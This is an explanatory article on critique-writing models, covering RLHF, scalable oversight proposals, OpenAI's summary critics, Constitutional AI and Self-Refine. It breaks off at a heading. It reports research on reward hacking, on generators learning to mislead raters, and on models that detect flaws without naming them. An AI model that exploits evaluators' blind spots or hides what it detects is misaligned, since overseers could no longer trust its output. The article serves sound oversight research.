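# Critique-writing models: from helping human evaluators to training AI systems

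## Why train a model to criticize another model's answers

A critique-writing model, or critic, is a language model trained or prompted to point out specific flaws in an answer, usually one written by a language model. A critique is a single comment in ordinary language, such as "the summary gives the wrong year for the treaty". OpenAI developed the two best-known critics to help people notice mistakes they would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries. CriticGPT, which criticizes code, followed in 2024.

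Developers now also use critics to score answers during training, to prompt models to rewrite their own answers, and to comment on code before programmers adopt it. In some of these uses, no person reads the critique. How far this departs from the original purpose of helping human evaluators depends on how developers train language models on human judgments, and on what happens when a judgment is wrong.

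### How a missed error enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Developers use it where no simple formula can score an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that became standard. It begins with a model that can already follow instructions, and then runs through four steps:

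1. The developer gives a prompt to the generator, the model that training should improve, and samples several answers.
2. A rater, a person whom the developer pays to judge answers, ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model's training data.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the rankings. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how well raters would like the answer.
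4. The generator answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step the developer takes pairs of answers, one that the rater chose and one that the rater rejected, and adjusts the reward model to lower this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. In the fourth step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the generator moves far from the starting model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that they need this penalty because the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and optimizing the generator too strongly for it makes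 the generator worse.

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that removes the negative numbers from a list, and one of two answers is this:

```python
def remove_negatives(numbers):
    for n in numbers:
        if n < 0:
            numbers.remove(n)
    return numbers
```

A short function that removes negative numbers from a list while looping over it fails when two of them are next to each other. Removing the first moves the second into a position the loop has already checked, so the second stays in the list. A hurried rater who tries only [4, -1, 5] gets [4, 5] and prefers the short function to a longer, correct one.

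The third step takes the rater's verdict as given. If the reward model scored the correct function 1 and the faulty one 0, but the rater preferred the faulty one, the loss is about 1.31, and training reduces it by raising the faulty function's score and lowering the correct one's. One bad label among thousands does little harm. But if raters regularly miss the same sort of bug, the reward model learns to score such code highly, and the fourth step uses that model to score answers nobody has rated. Ouyang and colleagues optimized their generator on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

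*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training acts on the score, which inherits the rater's weaknesses. A generator can then gain reward by exploiting scoring errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. In the paper's experiments, people approved wrong answers more often after RLHF, by about 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

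Those figures are doubtful. In the ICLR blogpost *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that it cut the stories in the reading task so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. They also found that the reward model never saw the story. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting they re-ran. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. It is still clear how missed errors can lead to a worse generator, but the original percentages are not a reliable measure of how much damage ordinary RLHF does.

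### Scalable oversight

Human evaluators would miss fewer errors with better pay and longer deadlines. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable. But on hard tasks, people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time, and the paper treats this problem as fundamental.

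Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. The term appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which focused mainly on the fact that a person can evaluate only a small fraction of a system's decisions. Later researchers put more weight on how hard those decisions are to evaluate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the design of training protocols that use AI systems to help people supervise those same systems accurately. The use of critics for this purpose draws on three proposals from 2018.

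*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies. The model then trains on the combined answer, which should be better than any it could produce alone, and the cycle repeats. The experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person on five toy problems, so they did not test whether people can split up real tasks this way.

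In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began with something close to a critic, a system that both answers questions and points out flaws in answers. They noted that a person who can't judge an answer may be unable to judge a criticism of it either. The criticism may itself be flawed, and so may the objection to it. Debate lets the exchange continue until it reaches a statement the person can judge. Their central claim about debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as something to test by experiment.

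Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A developer trains an assistant on a fairly simple task, and the assistant helps a person evaluate a more capable model on a harder one. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Few people could read every draft, but assistants could help a person give feedback by summarizing the plot and checking the spelling. They wrote that it was an important open question whether the assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next model.

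Saunders and colleagues cite all three proposals and describe critiques as a simple form of the assistance proposed in them. A critic needs only an answer to comment on, without a tree of subquestions or an opponent.

### Checking a flaw and finding one

RLHF already assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Training critics also assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer without one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of code, where verifying a reported bug is easier than finding it.

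The faulty function above shows the difference. To find the bug unaided, a rater has to think of testing neighboring negatives or know what Python does when a list shrinks during a loop. A rater given the critique "With two negatives in a row, the second survives; remove_negatives([-1, -2, 3]) returns [-2, 3]" can confirm the bug by running one line.

Critiques of code are relatively easy to check because anyone can run the code, but to check a critique that a summary neglects a story's main theme, the rater has to go back to the story. Critics also raise false alarms, which is why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes them as imperfect aids. When a critic finds nothing, the rater still has to evaluate the whole answer. Even a true critique can mislead, because the way evidence is framed can affect how a person interprets it, a problem that *When Honesty is Not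 Enough in AI Debate* (2026) discusses. Leike and colleagues had already noted an exception to the older assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. A bare yes or no may be no easier to evaluate than to produce, although an explanation of the answer usually is.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a related idea with 32 university graduates. Some answered multiple-choice questions directly, some criticized two earlier answers before choosing their own, and some criticized two earlier critiques before choosing. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 82.5% to 90.6% across these stages. Part of that rise comes from having more people's work to look at. A majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about the same effort as the last stage, reached 82%. The last stage's advantage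 over the vote was about nine points in mathematics and only about two on questions from a civil service exam.

They also had people judge AI models' work on questions too hard for most participants. In mathematics, people scored 44% unaided, 69% after reading two answers from the larger of two models, and 70% after reading its critiques too. Critiques helped more on an English test with the smaller model, raising accuracy from 59% to 67%. Participants in all of these tests were choosing answers rather than judging whether a critique was sound, so the support for the critics' assumption is indirect. The results do suggest that how much a critique helps varies a good deal with the task and the model.

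### Four uses of a critique

A critique changes nothing until someone or something acts on it. The table follows the comment about neighboring negatives through four uses.

| Use | Who reads the critique | What it changes | With the faulty function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted rating | A rater, before giving a judgment for training | The rating, and through it the reward model and the generator | The rater now prefers the correct function |
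| Assisted review | A person deciding whether to use a piece of work | That decision | A programmer declines to adopt the function |
| Critic reward | No person; software turns the critique or its verdict into a score | The generator's training | The generator receives a low score |
| Critique-guided revision | A model, often the one that wrote the answer | The answer, and the generator too if the rewrite becomes training data | The model writes a corrected function |

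Assisted rating and assisted review can look identical on the screen, where a person sees an answer and a list of alleged faults. But a rating becomes a training signal, while a review decides whether to accept an answer from a model already in use. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) draws the same distinction. Overlooking a bug during review lets one bad function through, whereas overlooking it during rating helps teach the generator that such functions are good.

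With critic reward, a person no longer judges each answer, though people may still have written the examples the critic learned from. A model may not respond to arguments as a person would. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the best voting method raised the accuracy of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker language models acting as judges made no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reaches a more favorable conclusion about using debate to label answers with rewards. Evidence that critiques help human raters is therefore not enough to show whether they help an automatic judge.

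Critique-guided revision doesn't always involve training. A chatbot can criticize its draft and send the user a better one while the underlying model stays unchanged. If the developer saves the better draft and trains the model on it, the critique changes the model without anyone having to give a rating.

### Three questions about what critics became

Telling the history of critics as one story combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that safety researchers built critics as a tool for human judges, that companies adopted the tool to train models, and that this training made the models stronger.

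Whether critics came to be used mainly in training can be judged partly from what companies publish about how they train and deploy their models. Whether this use made the models more capable is a separate question, which requires comparing generators trained with and without the critic under otherwise similar conditions. Training can also produce different kinds of gains. Lambert associates RLHF largely with style and subtle preferences, along with a smaller gain in capability. He credits a newer method, in which software checks whether an answer is right, with improving performance on tasks such as mathematics. A critic could plausibly contribute to either kind of gain.

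The remaining claim is that oversight research caused the change. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because models that judge answers came from more than one line of research. Lambert traces one line to a 2021 paper on training models to predict whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct, published the year before OpenAI's summary critics.

Helping human raters was a training use of critics from the start, so finding a critic in a training pipeline does not show that its purpose has changed. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes human evaluations as a training signal and says that OpenAI wanted assistants to help people provide feedback on hard tasks. Making models more capable was already an aim too. Christiano and colleagues wanted training signals for tasks beyond human judgment so that machine learning systems could perform new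 tasks and developers could specify complex goals more accurately. A clearer sign of a changed purpose would be a developer no longer using the human judgment that the critique was supposed to improve, and choosing critics by how much they raise the generator's test scores.

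## OpenAI's self-critiquing summarizers, 2022

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticize short summaries, then measured how many flaws raters found with and without the models' critiques. Each topic-based summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the tension in a story or the history of a church. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, most of them news. Raters wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about over 2,000 texts. They usually included a question that the text didn't address, so that the model also had to learn when to reply "No answer".

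### One model for six tasks

A single model learned to write, judge, criticize and revise summaries. One text it summarized was a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The story's last words, "Minecraft Steve", show that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft, which the model's summary left out. The table shows what the model produced for each task.

| Task | What the model receives besides the text and question | Output for the question "Summarize the story's setting" |
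|---|---|---|
| Answer | Nothing | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Judge the answer | The answer | Yes, it has a flaw |
| Criticize the answer | The answer | It should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | The answer and the critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
| Revise with a critique | The answer and the critique | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |
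| Revise directly | The answer | The old summary, plus a sentence saying that the setting is in a video game |

The researchers collected training data in three rounds and trained a new model after each. Raters first wrote questions and summaries. They then rated and ranked the first model's summaries, listed the flaws in each, and rewrote it to fix those flaws one at a time. They graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. Once a model could write critiques, raters read 8 to 16 of them per summary and marked which were valid and helpful. The final training set for topic-based summaries contained 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgments of critiques.

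The researchers trained their models entirely by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce what a person wrote, and used no reinforcement learning. Their critic therefore imitated raters' critiques, and the researchers thought it was unlikely to produce one that no rater would have written.

Saunders and colleagues trained one model on every task because they expected the critic would then have any information about a mistake that was available to the summarizer. A separate critic might miss a flaw simply because it was weaker than the summarizer.

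The critic always produces a critique, even of a perfect summary, because its prompt already states that there is a flaw. To sort good critiques from bad ones, the researchers took the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" on the judging tasks:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

When the model judges a summary, it scores how likely the summary is to be flawed, which the paper calls critiqueability. When it judges a critique, it gives a helpfulness score. These scores are only rough guides. For a story about a couple after an accident, the model gave two critiques helpfulness scores of 0.92 and 0.89, and a rater accepted the first but rejected the second.

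### The assistance experiment

In the main experiment, the researchers gave raters a summary and asked them to write as many different critiques of it as they could. The summary came from the model, a person trying to write a good summary, or the same person trying to write a misleading one with a hard-to-spot flaw. Raters critiqued each kind with or without help from the critic, for six conditions in total. For every question, the researchers recruited six raters who hadn't seen the text and assigned one to each condition.

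Assisted raters saw eight critiques by the model, minus any duplicates, ordered from highest to lowest helpfulness score. They could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it. There was no time limit. The researchers told raters to read only as much of the text as necessary, but to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. The researchers chose longer texts than those in the training data because they expected help to make more difference there.

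| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model summaries (7 is perfect) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Share of raters' critiques that the misleading summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

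The latest version of the paper, from June 2022, keeps the first version's main figures. Raters assisted by the model found about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. Most of the assisted raters' critiques came directly from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They took slightly longer, but only because they had more critiques to write.

In an earlier trial, raters found an average of 0.74 flaws unaided, 1.06 with four critiques from the model and 1.31 with eight, and spent about six minutes in each case. The researchers also tried highlighting passages that supported each critique, which saved raters a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting phrases that the critique and the text had in common saved almost as much time.

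Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions. For example, one person summarized a text's discussion of asynchronous programming in a single sentence, calling it one of Python's ways to run several tasks at once. An unaided rater scored this summary 7, while an assisted rater adopted the critique that it should explain how waiting tasks free the processor for others, and scored it 5. The critique is true, but how much a one-sentence summary should lose for this omission is a matter of taste, so a lower rating is not necessarily more accurate.

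### What the planted flaws test

Raters who read eight complaints about a summary may accept some that are wrong, which would raise the count of flaws without improving the evaluation. The misleading summaries were meant to test for this. The people who wrote these summaries recorded what was wrong with them in advance, so the researchers could check whether raters had found a particular real flaw.

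In one case, a person altered a summary of a text about government in Azerbaijan to make the Ministry of Internal Affairs responsible for preventing crimes by judges. The unaided rater complained only about omissions. The critic generated a comment that the ministry had no such responsibility, and the assisted rater adopted it unchanged. The critic was less useful on a summary about the Isle of Man Treasury. The planted flaw was that the summary didn't mention that most of the Treasury's duties weren't listed, and neither rater found it. The assisted rater adopted a different complaint, which the model had scored only 0.04 for helpfulness.

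Assisted raters could have found more planted flaws by carelessly accepting critiques, since a rater who adopted all eight would get credit whenever one of them named the planted flaw. The researchers therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge all the other critiques that raters submitted. These writers accepted nearly the same share with and without assistance, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the ones raters wrote alone. Assisted raters did submit more bad critiques, because they submitted more critiques overall. The published averages imply that about 0.4 critiques per summary were rejected with assistance and 0.2 without.

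The share of planted flaws found rose from 27% to 45%. If the two measurements are independent, this 18-point rise is about two and a half times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real effect, though its size is uncertain. The paper's introduction rounds the improvement to 50%, but the relative increase is two thirds.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, later described this method as a randomized controlled trial with deliberately introduced flaws. In episode 24 of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2023) asked him whether training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, who would then use them to train more critics of the same kind. Leike called the concern valid and important. He proposed deliberately training a model to be deceptive and measuring whether assisted people caught it. He also preferred to have models plant the flaws, because these would be more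 like the flaws that models actually introduce.

### Did the critiques improve ratings?

Raters in the experiment rated one summary at a time and listed its flaws. RLHF usually requires raters to choose the better of two answers, and Saunders and colleagues first tried testing critiques on that task. They treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the correct answer and tested whether critiques helped one person agree with it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that could have been noise. Measuring an effect this way took much more labeling, so the researchers switched to counting flaws.

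The experiment shows that critiques change which flaws raters report and how highly they rate a summary, but not that a reward model trained on those ratings would be more accurate. The researchers also didn't train a summarizer on assisted ratings, but listed doing so as a next step.

It is also unclear which weakness of human raters the critic made up for. People understand this task well and need at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Yet unaided raters, who had no deadline, missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, published later in 2022, Leike called the 50% improvement surprisingly strong for a model that wasn't superhuman, on a task that wasn't hard. He suggested that the raters may not have been very careful. If so, the critic mostly made up for limited attention, and the result can't show whether critics help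 on tasks where careful people still fail.

### Larger models write more useful critiques

Saunders and colleagues repeated the training with five starting models of different capability. Stronger models write better critiques, but their summaries also have fewer and subtler flaws to criticize. Raters judged fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries to be free of flaws, compared with over 30% for the best models.

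Critique ability improved faster. On summaries in which raters had found a flaw, larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own work more often than smaller ones did. The best model's critiques were much less helpful than those written by people, but more helpful than those of InstructGPT-style models, which had learned to follow instructions but had no training in criticism. Even so, the InstructGPT-style models did surprisingly well.

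The researchers were cautious about this trend. They had more training critiques of larger models' summaries, which may have slightly favored those models. The trend was also less clear on four artificial tasks that software can check. They wrote that they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and that it might disappear if both the summarizer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

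Later work has found similar trends with different models. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) trained critics based on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Their F1 score for identifying errors, which balances finding real errors against raising false alarms, rose from 12.5% at 1.5 billion parameters to 45.1% at 72 billion. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) reports consistent improvement with size within families of models that process both images and text. Its main judge was GPT-4.1, a model that tended to favor longer critiques.

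A model that can criticize on request may not do so unprompted. In *MMPCBench* (2026), models received flawed inputs with no request to look for errors, and on average they failed to object about two thirds of the time. Performance seemed to depend more on how each developer trained its model family than on model size.

### Revising a summary with its critique

The model that wrote a summary can also use a critique to revise it. Saunders and colleagues asked whether revisions based on critiques were better than revisions made without them. They selected critiques with best-of-N, a method that generates N candidates and keeps the one with the best score. The model wrote several critiques of its own summary and used the one with the highest helpfulness score to guide the revision. Because revising a perfect summary can only make it worse, the model kept the original if the revision had a worse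 flaw score.

With larger models, revisions guided by critiques selected through best-of-N were better than the original summaries, and seemed better than single revisions made without a critique. Without best-of-N selection, critique-guided revisions were not clearly better than those made without a critique. Small models' summaries barely improved with either kind of revision, and the results were exceptionally bad when the researchers kept a critique-guided revision regardless of its score.

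The comparison is less favorable to critiques once it accounts for computing cost. Writing eight critiques and using the best one takes much more computation than writing one direct revision. The researchers tried spending the extra computation in other ways:

- Writing eight new summaries from scratch and keeping the one with the best flaw score costs about as much, and did about as well as revision with selected critiques.
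- Writing eight direct revisions of the same summary and keeping the best, a form of rejection sampling, appeared to do better than revision with selected critiques.

These results are noisy, and the researchers concluded only that critiques may not be competitive with equal compute. In one of their samples, the critique made no difference. The model had summarized a text about a 1997 cricket tournament without saying who won. In the selected critique, the model said to mention the winner, and the revision added that Sri Lanka won, but the direct revision, written without a critique, was identical.

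A critique that helps a person may not help a model. A person may not know that the summary leaves out the winner, but a model that has just reread the text may add it without the critique. The study used revision mainly to check critique quality and didn't train models on the revised summaries. Other researchers began that kind of training later in 2022.

### Flaws a model detects but does not name

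A critic helps a rater only through what it writes. Suppose a model gives a bad summary a high flaw score but then writes a critique about its grammar. Some information about the real problem is present in the model, but the rater never gets it. Saunders and colleagues wanted to measure how often this happens. They compared three abilities:

- Generation (G) is writing a good answer.
- Discrimination (D) is telling a flawed answer from a good one.
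- Critique (C) is naming a flaw that a person will accept as real.

Answers, scores and critiques have no obvious common scale, so the researchers compared the three abilities by using each to choose between several answers to the same question, then checking how good the chosen answer was. For G, they took an answer at random. For D, they took the answer with the lowest flaw score. For C, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers took the answer with the least serious valid critique. For their main results, they chose between two answers (best-of-2).

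For example, one summary of the Minecraft story, A, might leave out the video game, while another, B, mentions the game but not the narrator and is better overall. If the model gives A a flaw score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.6, discrimination correctly selects B.

The model now writes a critique of each summary. Its critique of A is "The answer could be clearer in its pronoun use", a complaint that the real critic made about two other summaries. The person rejects it. Its critique of B is that the narrator is missing, which the person accepts as a minor flaw. Using the critiques to choose between the summaries therefore favors A, the worse one. The model's score was right about A, but its critique would not have shown a rater why.

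To turn many such choices into a single number, the researchers compare each chosen answer with an ordinary one from the same model and count how often it wins. Even perfect choices won't win every time. Suppose they draw the ordinary answer at random from the same pair and count a tie as half a win. Half the time the opponent is A, and B wins. The other half it is B itself, which is a tie:

best possible win rate = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

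The best of N answers is compared with itself 1/N of the time, and this counts as half a win, so the maximum win rate is 1 − 1/(2N). Choosing an answer at random gives a win rate of 50%, which is the value for G.

A method that picks the better of two answers with probability p has a win rate of 0.25 + 0.5p. If discrimination picks the better summary in 80% of pairs and critique does so in 60%, their win rates are 65% and 55%. These invented figures give three gaps:

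| Gap | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Generator–discriminator (GD) | 65 − 50 = 15 points | The model can recognize better answers than it usually writes |
| Generator–critique (GC) | 55 − 50 = 5 points | Showing critiques to a person helps select better answers |
| Critique–discriminator (CD) | 65 − 55 = 10 points | The model's scores identify bad answers that its critiques don't expose |

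The CD gap matters most for oversight. Because the same model detects flaws and writes critiques, a positive gap suggests that it can detect some flaws that it doesn't put into words. Leike told Filan that a discriminator is a useful comparison because fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network, so training on enough examples should bring out any information the model has about a flaw. A small gap would therefore be reassuring, since the critic should then be able to point out malicious code that a copy of the model had hidden in a program.

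A positive gap has more ordinary explanations too. A discriminator can use clues that aren't flaws. For example, it might recognize the writing style of a rater who tends to write poor summaries, and give those summaries high flaw scores without any information about what is wrong with them. Some judgments are also hard to explain, even for people, who can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but may struggle to say how.

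### Mixed results on the gaps

On topic-based summaries, all three gaps were positive. The CD gap, between critique and discrimination, stayed about the same size as models grew, so critique ability improved but did not catch up with discrimination. Raters who saw eight critiques of each summary could choose better than those who saw one, but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

The artificial tasks gave a different picture. Software generated the problems, checked the answers and checked the critiques, so human error played no part.

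| Task | What counts as a critique | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | Any flaw that a rater accepts | Positive, with no trend as models grew |
| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds | A clause that doesn't hold | Positive |
| Addition of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Alphabetizing a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order | Negative |
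| RACE: two multiple-choice questions about a text | The question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it | Negative |

A negative gap seems to mean that the model explained more flaws than it could detect. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their method caused this. When the model guesses at a flaw, the checking software discards wrong guesses without penalty, while the discriminator gets no such help. They thought the gap would be positive if the model had to judge its own critiques, but didn't test this. The gap may have shrunk as models grew on most of the artificial tasks, but it widened on RACE. They concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether the CD gap could be closed in general.

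Leike was more hopeful six months later. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he described the gap on summaries as surprisingly small. His team had since struggled to demonstrate the problem cleanly on toy tasks or on coding problems made for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink with model size.

A related effect appears in newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into that reasoning. On grade-school math problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases although their written reasoning still contained the mistake. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6% of cases, while a small Qwen3 model did so in about 43%.

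Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors. They checked whether the models had memorized the answers or solved the problems afresh, and the effect persisted. It almost vanished when the mistakes were the models' own, with silent recovery in at most 1.9% of problems. The researchers didn't ask the models for critiques, so the experiment isn't a new measurement of the CD gap. But it shows that a model's answers can somehow take into account errors that its written comments leave out.

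### Critiques as a training signal

The gaps also let the researchers check whether critiques would be useful in training without doing that training. If a person who reads critiques can pick out better summaries, then rewarding the model according to those choices should improve it. They wrote that they hoped to "use critiques for better training signal on difficult tasks".

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published two months after the paper, gave the critic the same role, listing it among several assistants for human evaluators. It described the company's overall aim as building a training signal that would still work for very capable systems, and warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

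Saunders and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve and to check. In ordinary RLHF, a person has to recognize a good answer. With an ideal critic, the person would only have to recognize a good critique, and an answer would count as good if it met this condition:

for every possible critique of the answer, the person rejects the critique

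The models search, and the person judges one critique at a time. Researchers believe that some problems of this form are harder than any whose solutions a person could check directly. Adding critiques of critiques, as in recursive reward modeling, would extend the range further. But the analogy assumes a critic with unlimited computing power. A real critic misses flaws, and a generator trained against it can learn to produce those flaws. The OpenAI researchers raised this danger, noting that if a model can write better answers than its critiques can justify, training on those critiques may reward answers that only look good.

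In one of the paper's smaller tests, a person judged critiques to choose among several summaries. Choosing among four gave better results than choosing among two, but choosing among eight was possibly worse than choosing among four. The data were noisy, but one would expect a decline if choosing among more summaries starts to favor those whose flaws the critic overlooks.

The other test involved no human evaluator. The model had to tell an honest summary from a misleading one by comparing either its flaw scores for the two summaries or the helpfulness scores of the best critique it could write about each. The second method improved with more critiques, but it never matched the first and seemed to level off below it. The researchers suggested that the helpfulness score may have favored nitpicks over serious flaws, and that larger models might do better. On this evidence, a developer who wanted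 an automatic reward in 2022 would have done better to train a model to judge answers directly than to have it score critiques.

### The study's limitations

The researchers considered the ease of the task an important limitation, because help should matter most where people struggle and success on an easy task may not carry over to harder ones. They also had no reliable way to establish which summaries were good. Raters may have trusted the critic too much, and some of their judgments were inconsistent. One assisted rater marked a critical error in a misleading summary and still gave it 7 out of 7.

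Raters agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better. This gives no support to the assumption that critiques are generally easier to judge than answers. It doesn't refute the assumption either, because ranking two critiques is harder than deciding whether one of them is valid.

Some problems would remain even with a better critic. A model may be unable to explain a flaw in words. On matters of taste, raters may never agree that an answer has no flaws. And some questions don't become easier when broken into critiques. A proposal for dealing with climate change might draw an objection about its economic effects, and that objection could be as hard to assess as the proposal itself.

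The method was also expensive to repeat because it required large models and several rounds of human work. To help further research, Saunders and colleagues released their training data for topic-based summaries, along with the critiques, ratings and planted flaws from the assistance experiment. They recommended moving to harder tasks with more objective answers, including code. OpenAI's next well-known critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code.

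## Models that revise their own answers, 2022 to 2023

In December 2022, six months after OpenAI's summary study, the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a method for training a model on answers revised in response to critiques. The company wanted to train an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why, without paying people to label answers as harmful. The model criticizes its own answers, and no rater reads the critiques.

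### Constitutional AI: training on revised answers

Anthropic began with a model that it had trained by RLHF to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. People had written 42,496 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and a model generated another 140,335. The supervised stage turned these prompts into training data in five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt. When a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app.
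2. Software adds a prewritten request to identify what is harmful in the answer. The model writes a critique, which points out that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Software adds a request to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The model now advises against hacking the wifi.
4. The model criticizes and revises its latest answer again, until there are four revisions. Each round uses one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, which specify what kind of harm to look for.
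5. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the original prompts paired with the revisions, leaving out the critiques.

The set of principles is called the "constitution". People supplied the principles and a few sample critiques and revisions, and Anthropic still used human ratings to train the models to be helpful. To preserve that helpfulness, Anthropic mixed ordinary helpful answers into the fine-tuning data.

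In comparisons, crowdworkers judged the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful model that had written the revisions, but more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. They judged it less helpful than either. A second stage, which used a model's preferences between pairs of answers instead of critiques, reduced harm further. The supervised stage used critiques to produce training data meant to change the model's behavior, and nothing in these results suggests that it made the model more capable.

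Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by having models revise answers with and without writing a critique first. They scored the revisions with a reward model trained on human judgments of harm. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. OpenAI similarly found that a single, unselected critique brought no clear benefit.

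The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The second revision already said that stealing was illegal, but in its next critique the model wrote that the answer should point this out. In the critique after that, it wrote that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children. These errors did little harm because the first revision had already removed the advice on stealing. The researchers kept the critiques in their method because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. They compared only the revisions, so it is unknown whether a model trained on direct revisions would have been worse.

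### Self-Refine: revision without training

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used three separate prompts to have a single model, with no further training, write an answer, give feedback on it, and rewrite it. The model repeats the feedback and rewriting steps up to four times, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt, stopping early if its feedback indicates that the answer is good enough.

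The prompts include examples of feedback that names a specific problem and proposes a fix. For instance, given a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model comments that the loop is slow, suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, and then rewrites the function to use it.

Across seven tasks, the method improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The table gives four of the results for GPT-4.

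| Task | Measure | One answer | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a conversation | How often judges preferred it | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Make a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Solve grade-school math problems | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Members of the research team did the human judging, without knowing which method had produced each answer. Specific feedback helped more than a general request to improve or no feedback. When ChatGPT optimized programs, it scored 27.5% with specific feedback, 26.0% with a general request and 24.8% with no feedback.

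The method barely helped with math because the models rarely detected their own mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When the researchers let the model revise only answers that were actually wrong, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. They also examined 35 failures in math and code optimization and attributed 94% of them to the feedback, usually because it proposed the wrong fix. The model seldom failed to apply good feedback.

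### Shepherd: a critic trained on forum replies

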